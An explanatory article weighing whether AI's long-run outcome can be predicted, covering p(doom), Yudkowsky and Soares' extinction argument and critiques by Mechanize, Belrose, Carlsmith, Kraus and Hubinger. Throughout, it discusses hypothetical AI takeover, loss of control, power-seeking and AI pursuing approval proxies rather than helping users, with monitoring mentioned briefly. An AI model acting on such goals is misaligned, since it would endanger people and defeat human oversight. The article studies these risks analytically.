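# Can the long-run outcome of AI be known in advance? Optimists, pessimists and the dispute over a path to a good future

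## What is being predicted, and who predicts what

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from an enormous body of text. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Several of these companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, but nobody has done so yet. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that such a machine could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

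The dispute is about how advanced AI will affect humanity in the long run. Pessimists, whom critics call "doomers" or "doomsayers", think catastrophe is likely if companies build superintelligence on their present course. Optimists think a good outcome is likely on roughly the same course. Agnostics think nobody can justify a confident prediction either way. Much of the disagreement is about whether alignment, the work of making AI systems' goals and behavior match what people intend, will keep pace with their capabilities.

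The question has become more urgent in late 2026 because AI now does a good deal of the work of developing AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, though the newest models came closer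 than those of a year before. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also begun to publish figures on its own laboratory, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of what Anthropic measured, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

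### Four long-run outcomes

Extinction, meaning that no humans remain, is the easiest outcome to define. Most writers who expect it think a very capable system would cause it without malice, as a side effect of pursuing some aim that has no place for people.

In a permanent loss of control, people are still alive, but AI systems decide what happens to the world and people have no way to take that power back. This could happen in a week, or over decades as governments and firms hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason. Anthropic has described one such scenario, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, in which AI systems build their own successors at a pace limited only by computing power, and rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." If a system escapes its operators but engineers shut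 it down a few days later, the loss of control is not permanent. The incident may be serious, but the long-run outcome is still open.

Gradual ordinary change is the outcome in which AI affects society much as earlier technologies did. The change can still be large. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal". This outcome can include lost jobs, fraud, accidents and new weapons, as long as people keep dealing with them through laws, courts and firms much as they did before.

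Flourishing means a very large and lasting improvement in human life. The usual examples are an end to most disease and poverty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes AI as a "country of geniuses" working on science. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all broadly envision great abundance that society then shares out, according to Cosmos Institute's guide to the wider debate, *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*.

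The borders between these outcomes are not sharp. If machines did all the paid work and people lived comfortably on dividends and state payments but no longer decided much, some readers would call that flourishing and others would call it loss of control. A small group of people who used AI to rule everyone else permanently would fit none of the four neatly. Where people draw the lines also affects their p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This number has become the shorthand for the whole dispute. Someone might give 5% to extinction and a further 15% to a world in which humans survive without control. With the same beliefs, their p(doom) would be 5% if "comparable" covers only mass death and 20% if it also covers loss of control.

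### Outcome, path and date

A forecaster can predict what AI will lead to, how that will happen, or when. People often shift between these questions while arguing, although evidence on one may have little bearing on the others.

Predictions of dates attract the most attention. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier because METR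 estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. An optimist could accept the new date, because the forecast doesn't cover whether the outcome will be good.

Predicting the path of AI is separate from predicting when it will reach a given point. The same METR report convinced the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would take over AI research sooner than he had thought, as he wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He changed his mind only somewhat about whether progress would then speed itself up until it reached superintelligence. More research labour yields more progress only if other resources do not run short, and experiments need computing power, which might still hold the process back. Neither change in his view concerned whether the outcome would be good or bad.

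Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists, claim to know the outcome but not the path to it or the date. They call this kind of prediction an "easy call". Someone defending a hopeful view is instead asked for a positive path, a sequence of steps from the present to a good long-run outcome that somebody can state and defend.

Most predictions about AI are also conditional, and readers easily miss the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They do not predict that anyone must build it, and they campaign to prevent it. One person might give a 95% chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence, but a 50% chance that governments stop them first. Leaving aside other dangers, that person's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Another person might be sure that nothing will stop the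 companies, and give a 48% chance of catastrophe once they succeed. Both report the same p(doom), but they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether a treaty could work.

### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. They think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and they want a global treaty to shut down its development. Current alignment research does not reassure them. Cosmos Institute places them at the most extreme end of opinion on how to govern AI.

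Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are near the other end. They run Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all human labour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to the book, they grant that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom, but complain that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They expect developers to achieve alignment through ordinary development, by releasing a system, seeing where it goes wrong and improving the next, as they have with successive generations of language models. Mechanize also expects full automation to make the world so productive that rents, dividends and welfare could keep people out of poverty even if wages collapse.

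Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit comfortably with either pair. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A person could accept the description and doubt the prediction. They mainly object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which they find in both utopian and dystopian visions. Their prediction covers only the "foreseeable" future, a shorter period than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not always contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, even when they seem to.

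Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the agnostic of the four. Cowen thinks it is almost impossible to predict with any certainty how AI will develop, even over the next few years, and bases this view mainly on the history of earlier technologies. Cowen still takes a side on policy and, along with Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, favours letting development continue and responding to particular harms as they appear. Others conclude from the same uncertainty that the world should slow down.

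Many people hold views between these positions. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, take catastrophe seriously enough to want governments ready to license the most advanced systems and order pauses, but they do not share Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty. Ball and Cowen accept that AI carries real risks. Amodei is hard to place because he expects enormous benefits and runs one of the companies building the technology, but has also called for slower development of the most advanced systems. The accelerationists around the investor Marc Andreessen, who regard speeding up technology as a moral duty, are more extreme than Mechanize in attitude, though not always in what they predict.

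Some of these people reject the labels. A person who expects superintelligence to be fatal may think a treaty against it is quite achievable, and so feel like an optimist. Bengio, whom journalists tend to call a pessimist, has answered that the issue is prudence, which does not depend on believing in any particular scenario. The labels describe only how likely someone thinks a good or bad outcome is, not their views on open-source software, regulation or a pause.

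The Cosmos Institute traces disagreement about AI's long-run outcome to people's prior commitments about what a mind is, how knowledge grows and how a society should act under uncertainty. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the available evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. The institute also notes that certain opinions tend to occur together. People who want precautionary government policy also tend to think that a machine could combine any degree of intelligence with any goal, though a person could consistently hold one view without the other.

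### What a probability can mean

When two people argue over whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50%, it helps to know where such a number could come from.

An inductive probability comes from counting past cases. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on p(doom), points out that anybody with the same records could repeat the calculation. The past cases that a forecaster counts are called the reference class. Graunt's choice of reference class was obvious, but superintelligence has no earlier examples, so a forecaster who wants to count has to decide which other cases are similar enough.

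A deductive probability comes from a theory of how something works. We can give a six one chance in six without throwing the die, because the die is symmetrical. Astronomers can likewise calculate the probability that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth by applying the laws of motion to its observed positions and allowing for measurement error. They don't need a record of similar asteroids, but the laws must be right.

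A p(doom) is normally a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something, whether or not data or a model supports it. Two careful people with the same information can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. The term p(doom) began as an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have since collected many such figures.

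Outsiders can still test a forecaster's subjective probabilities if she has made enough forecasts. She is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, those to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. A handful of forecasts is too few to judge this. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of ten unrelated events, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

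In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she saw one chance in five of a result under about 15 hours and one in five of a result over about 40. If she is well calibrated and makes many forecasts like this, about three in five of the results will fall inside the range. Seven weeks later a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours lies inside her range, although METR had changed its tasks in between, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Cotra can make a new forecast every January, and after enough years anyone can check how well calibrated she is, but no forecaster can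 build up such a record on the long-run outcome of AI, because it happens only once.

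## The argument that the ending can be predicted though the path cannot

Yudkowsky and Soares fill much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with parables and a long fictional story, but their argument is short. They condense it to a few sentences in *Are you just pessimistic?*, an entry in the book's online supplement, where they answer readers' questions. With one step added that they defend elsewhere, it has four premises:

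1. People will build AI that is far smarter than any human.
2. Present methods give them very little power to choose its goals.
3. Most of the goals it could have leave no place for humans.
4. It will get what it steers toward.

If all four are true, the AI will remake the world to serve some goal of its own, and people will not survive. "Goal" here refers only to behavior. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and usually wins, whether or not it feels anything.

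*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasons for the first premise. Companies openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, AI can speed up AI research, and no known law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. The book's title is conditional, so it doesn't depend on this premise.

The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted", because engineers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. In the supplement's entry on why an AI might not pursue the aim its developers trained into it, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving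 looks from the owner, or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn today, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter and could choose its own surroundings.

For the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are hardly ever the most efficient means to an end. A powerful AI pursuing some unrelated end would therefore have no reason to keep people around, and it would take the land, energy and materials they live on.

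### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction gives two everyday examples, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, of how the ending can be an easy call when the path to it is a hard call. If you buy a lottery ticket, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but it is safe to predict that you will lose. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will have melted.

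It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know how the draw works, not only because we don't know which numbers will come up. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, all equally likely. Someone who knew that the ticket holder had bribed the operator would make a different prediction, even though the number of possible results would be the same.

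In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story of an AI takeover isn't a prediction, because a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path unlikely. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of happening as told, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. They are confident about the ending because they think nearly all the other paths lead there too.

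A critic can apply the same arithmetic to their argument, which also has several steps. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity could escape catastrophe. He estimated a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such AI, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods succeed if ordinary training fails, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and 20% that the AI is unable to defeat humanity. Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

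Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that this method can make almost anything look improbable, including humanity's survival. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, its chance of extinction over the century is 63%. Harms also pointed out that the failures are connected. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are also less likely to work. If the three middle figures fall to 40% each, the answer rises from 2.6% to about 16%. Harms added that the list omits some routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient superintelligence to kill.

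### A chess program and eight whales

Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human player. You can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* to argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but its success becomes easier.

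They also argue that someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result, because a player who knows all the rules still can't see all their consequences. If a much stronger opponent makes a move that looks pointless to you, it is sensible to infer that the opponent has seen something you haven't, and to expect to lose even if you can't say how.

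The chess example shows that an ending can be predictable when the path isn't, and it supports the premise that a superintelligence gets what it steers toward, but it has no bearing on what the AI will steer toward. We know Stockfish will try to win because its programmers built it to. If they had built an equally skilled program that tried to lose, we could predict its defeats just as confidently. An optimist who thinks developers can give a superintelligence good goals could use the same example to argue that nothing would stop it from achieving them.

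Chess also gives both sides equal armies. A master who starts with an extra queen and rook can expect to beat Stockfish, because skill makes up for only so much material. Humans facing an AI would start with the laboratories, power stations and soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this advantage would not help, and compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus is less sure, because companies could make it harder to steal a model, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. Billions of other AI agents might also exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, so the objection depends on whether developers can choose an AI's goals.

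Yudkowsky and Soares use an example about purple whales to answer readers who have heard hopeful and frightening stories and conclude that the truth is somewhere in between. Suppose someone says that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill a book with stories of how this came about, and another could fill a book with stories in which it didn't. Nobody would conclude from the two books that the prediction has a middling chance of coming true, because it is far too specific to come true unless something powerful is trying to make it true. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good future with superintelligence is a similarly narrow target, and that in all the hopeful stories the world hits it by chance.

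Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning in an older essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, where he predicts that aliens will have no sense of humour. He considers this a cautious claim because minds with humour are a small part of all possible minds, though it sounds bold to humans. He calls such a claim an "antiprediction".

The whale example is a good reason not to count stories, but it supports pessimism only if a good future really is that narrow and nothing is steering toward it. Narrowness alone proves little. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter include a working bicycle, but we can safely predict that there will be bicycles in ten years because people will go on making them. Nobody is trying to breed eight purple whales, whereas many people are trying to build AI that leaves humans alive and free. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers are trying to do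 this but deny that they know how. The whale comparison therefore can't support the claim that developers have little power over an AI's goals, because it already assumes that claim.

### Counting goals

The argument moves from "most possible goals are bad" to "the goal will be bad". Suppose 1,000 different goals would all make an AI behave well in training. Some would also be good for people if the AI became superintelligent, and the rest would be fatal. The table shows how likely the AI is to have a fatal goal under four invented assumptions.

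| Good goals | Fatal goals | What training favours | Chance of a fatal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | Nothing: every goal is equally likely | 99% |
| 10 | 990 | Each good goal is 10 times as likely as each fatal one | 91% |
| 10 | 990 | Each good goal is 1,000 times as likely as each fatal one | 9% |
| 990 | 10 | Each fatal goal is 1,000 times as likely as each good one | 91% |

In the third case, the good goals have a total weight of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 and the fatal ones 990, so the chance of a fatal goal is 990 out of 10,990. The first three cases have the same number of fatal goals but very different results. In the last case almost every goal is good, but the AI will probably still be fatal. The result depends on how training distributes probability over the goals, and the number of good and fatal goals determines it only if training favours none of them.

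Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this kind of reasoning in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, more than a year before the book appeared. They were answering the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that an AI might learn to fake good behaviour during training partly because so many different goals would give it a reason to. Belrose and Pope showed that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary machine learning. In one example, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers on those 992 pairs and wrong answers on nearly all the rest. If every function were equally likely, the network would have no real chance of learning to add, but such networks do learn to add pairs they have never seen.

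Networks can learn functions that fit their training data but fail on new examples. The AI Optimists essay describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks got almost everything right in training but less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions even though they were nearby, and produced a network with similar parameters that got 98.5% right on new data.

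This is a sound objection to counting, but it doesn't show that training favours good goals. Goldstein and colleagues tested their networks on new examples of the same task, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about an AI in circumstances unlike any in its training. Two AIs with quite different goals could both do well on every test that resembles the training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale with a video game. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program largely learned to go for the coin. The barn painter's problem is therefore real, but the researchers could fix it easily in this case because they knew what had gone wrong.

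Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that all goals are equally likely. In a supplement entry on whether learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to share human concerns, they answer "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, who won't produce the works of Shakespeare. If you settle for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct the typing errors, the monkeys' chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. This would be the second case in the table, in which training favours good goals, but not by enough. We can calculate the monkeys' chances because we assume they hit the keys at random, but nobody can calculate how strongly training on human writing favours goals that people could live with. The comparison therefore illustrates what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about AI without giving a reason to believe it.

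Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize make a similar complaint. When a coworker brings cookies to the office, many motives could explain it, and perhaps most of them are not generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. However, we know that coworkers have human brains and upbringings, and that very few of them are poisoners. Whether anything comparable justifies trusting an AI depends on what training does to it. Both camps argue about this by analogy with evolution, the one process that has already produced intelligent beings.

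### Evolution and gradient descent

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI. A model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the result, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result, and repeats this with the next batch. In natural selection, genes that help organisms reproduce become more common because those organisms leave more descendants. Both processes improve outward performance in small steps, and neither involves any understanding of what it produces.

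Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants something else. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception, and few are eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll that Yudkowsky and Soares ran partly for fun, nearly half of respondents said they would not pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes put into each of a million children, even though this would spread their genes as much as having tens of thousands of ordinary children.

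*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another entry in the supplement, explains how this happens. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, not because it knows winter is coming. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have planned for it. Similarly, our ancestors needed good food before they could understand nutrition, and a taste for sugar led them to it. Sweetness was a good enough proxy for nutrition at the time. Then people learned to make sweets, which have little nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training has the same weakness. Examples in which a user approves of an answer fit the goal of winning the user's approval as well as they fit the goal of helping the user.

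Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime and far less information than its brain. They compare this to designing a learning program and letting it train a network on its own, where it would be no surprise if the network turned out oddly. Gradient descent acts directly on every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think it resembles learning in a human brain much more than it resembles evolution, and that human learning is fairly predictable. For example, a child raised in a society where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

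The best reply comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* but argue that it makes things worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, and has to specify a whole body and brain. It had no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to produce this result was to build creatures that really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has far more room to work with. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up roughly a thousand times as much space as the genome. Training can fill that space with a huge number of separate patterns for sounding friendly, and nothing forces it to find the compact solution of being friendly, just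 as a person can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

*Human Values Are Contingent* also has an answer to the moneylending example. It suggests that early humans worked out what others were feeling by using their own brains as a model, and that this is why we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. A child who takes on a society's morals already has a brain of this kind, but an AI did not start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people as something foreign.

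This reply considerably weakens the Mechanize objection. Precise control over parameters gives precise control over behaviour in training, but the two sides disagree about behaviour outside it. The reply also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own case, because if gradient descent differs this much from natural selection, contraception and sugar are weaker evidence about what AI will do. Evolution is still proof that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it, but we can't infer from it how often that will happen under a very different process. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their account of how kindness arose is partly guesswork, and that biologists have no complete theory of it.

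Other critics point to the people in charge. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding rather than evolution, because a breeder has a purpose, looks at each litter and decides which animals to breed from. Harms agrees that having intelligent designers who can check, anticipate and adapt is an important difference, and it gives him some hope. But he doubts they will anticipate enough. He argues that evolution failed because it had no way to prepare humans for condoms, and that developers would have to prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet. His example is a copy of a human mind, running on a computer, that has edited itself to want nothing but accounting work. Practically nothing in a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being.

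In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith adds another difference between evolution and AI training. Until recently no human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made people want it as such. Early in training, a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, and developers can then try to attach its motives to those concepts. Carlsmith grants that knowing what honesty is doesn't make anyone honest, but it does make honesty easier to aim at.

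Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, also disputes how narrow the target is. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals and unlimited power might leave a worthless world, but he argues that developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power. Its motives could be quite strange as long as it refused. Image-recognition systems classify pictures in ways no human would, and many are still reliable enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient AI is better to attempt first, but they expect the attempt to fail. Even Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives.

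None of these replies justifies near certainty. Harms says that a non-expert who reads the book, a single short introduction, should not come away as pessimistic as its authors, who spent years looking for solutions and found none. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover. He asked how anyone could be so sure that all present work on alignment, including work that AI itself helps with, will fall short.

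### Which premises are matters of logic

The argument isn't valid as it stands. Even if most possible goals leave no place for humans, it doesn't follow that the AI will have one of those goals, as the invented numbers show. The argument becomes valid if the premise is instead that the goals training actually produces leave no place for humans. Anyone who accepts that premise, and accepts that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, must also accept the claim in the book's title.

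The stronger premise is an empirical claim about what a particular kind of training does to a particular kind of network, so examining the idea of a goal can't settle it. How much control developers have over an AI's goals is also an empirical question, and the answer can change. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries could probably learn to control those goals. Whether anyone will build superintelligence depends on engineering, money and politics.

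Whether a superintelligence gets what it steers toward depends partly on how the word is defined. If it means a system better than all of humanity at steering events, it will nearly always win, and the factual question is whether companies will ever build one. If it means only AI that outdoes the best individual humans, it would be easier to build, but the definition no longer implies that it will win. Such a system might reason better than every biologist alive, for example, and still have to wait months for its experiments to finish.

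## Facts that deduction cannot supply

A valid argument guarantees only that its conclusion is true if its premises are. Two people can therefore accept the same argument about AI, disagree about the facts that go into it, and reach almost opposite conclusions without either making a mistake in logic.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that catastrophe requires three steps: someone builds superintelligence, it ends up with goals that are fatal to people, and people fail to stop it. They each give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

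| Step | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | 95% | 90% |
| Its goals are fatal to people | 95% | 10% |
| People fail to stop it | 95% | 10% |
| All three happen | 86% | 0.9% |

Ann multiplies 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 and gets about 0.86, while Ben multiplies 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 and gets 0.009. Her answer is about 95 times his, though they nearly agree on whether anyone will build superintelligence. They can't close the gap by going over the logic again, because they disagree about how likely the AI is to have fatal goals and whether people would stop it. If new experiments persuaded Ben that fatal goals were 95% likely, his answer would rise to about 9%, but Ann's would still be about ten times as high because Ben would still expect people to stop the AI.

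According to Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, public disputes about AI policy often look like clashes of values but come from unstated factual assumptions. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar panels around the sun that would collect about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world uses. Two months earlier, Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Even if they care equally about safety and prosperity, someone who shares Cowen's expectation will find emergency measures absurd, while someone who takes Christiano's seriously will find ordinary policy far too slow.

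### Hume on causes

Both sides of this dispute have drawn on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that an AI could understand the world perfectly and still have any goal at all. Hume's theory of how people learn about causes is much less helpful to a confident pessimist. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he wrote that the power of one object to produce another is "never discoverable merely from their idea". You can work out the angles of a triangle by thinking, but someone who had never come across water could not deduce from its appearance that it drowns people.

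"Superintelligence would kill everyone" is a claim about cause and effect. Hume held that only experience can support such claims, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. People who apply Hume to AI this way want wider margins of error and more experiments on real systems, and they do not conclude that AI is safe.

One reply is that Hume's principle doesn't specify how much experience a prediction needs, or what kind. Pessimists also start from experience, of evolution, chess programs and neural networks, and their critics dispute what can be concluded from it. Scientists routinely reason beyond what anyone has observed. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, using well-tested theories of radiation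 and nuclear reactions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of the goals that training produces, so this reply supports the pessimists' method but not any particular estimate.

Past observations can also mislead. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* contains a parable about Bernie Bankman, whose investment scheme has always paid out. His spokesperson argues that observation shows Bankman giving people money. A sceptic answers that Bankman may be paying old investors with new investors' money to attract more of it. The payments fit both theories, so a thousand more wouldn't show which was true. The parable is a good answer to anyone who treats the good behaviour of today's AI as proof that future AI will behave well. But our suspicion of Bankman also comes partly from experience, because we know of similar schemes that collapsed.

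Uncertainty about the arguments also limits how confident an optimist can be. If you see a 10% chance that you will one day have good reason to put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, you can't consistently put it below 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05) today. Likewise, a pessimist who sees a 10% chance of later having good reason to lower her estimate to 50% can't consistently put the risk at 99% now, because even if she were certain of catastrophe in all other cases, her average estimate would be 95%.

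Hume warned in his essay "Of Commerce" that people making practical plans should not "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something unexpected will upset it. He made an exception for reasoning about general subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares could claim that exception, since they predict a general result rather than the path to it, but they would still need to know what training does.

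### What goals training produces

Kraus reviewed their book for the online magazine Lawfare and found that the case depends on three questions it doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw lessons about the difficulty of alignment from three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker. Kraus answers that analogies can support either side. Nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants. An analogy can suggest what might go wrong in training, but researchers still have to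 check whether it does.

Pessimists often argue that an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says they assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the assumption by arguing that rewarding a system for success in difficult tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. Amodei himself observes that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. His evidence about present models is real, but it may not apply to models with much more of this training.

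In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recalls the probabilities of catastrophe he gave at the start of 2024 for several ways that training could go wrong. He gave 5–10% to the danger that merely learning to predict text would produce a misaligned AI, and 10–15% to the danger that later training would bring out a malicious character from among the many that a model can imitate. He gave the highest figure, 20–25%, to heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps the AI succeed.

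By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the figure for text prediction to 1–5%, because much larger models had shown no sign of the problem. He was still most worried about training on long tasks, which companies had hardly begun. A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that today's AI already gives evidence about the hard part of the problem, because it shows that intelligence doesn't always look like "ruthless optimization". Hubinger could agree and still expect training on long tasks to produce a different kind of system.

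### How suddenly ability rises

If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from the faults of each generation before building the next. If it jumps from roughly human ability to far beyond it, they will have no intermediate systems to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided, and guesses that they are thinking of something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are only a few times larger.

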